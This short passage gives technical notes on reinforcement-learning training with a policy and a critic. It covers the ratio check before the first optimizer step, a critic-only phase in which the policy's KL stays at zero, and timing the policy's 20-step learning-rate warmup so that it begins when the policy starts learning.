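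Before the first optimizer step, the ratio test should pass with all of these settings in place. The critic then trains alone, so the policy's approximate KL should stay at zero during that phase. The policy's warmup should start when the policy starts to learn. If the scheduler counts steps from the beginning of the run, the 20 warmup steps will already be over, and the policy will take its first step at the full learning rate.
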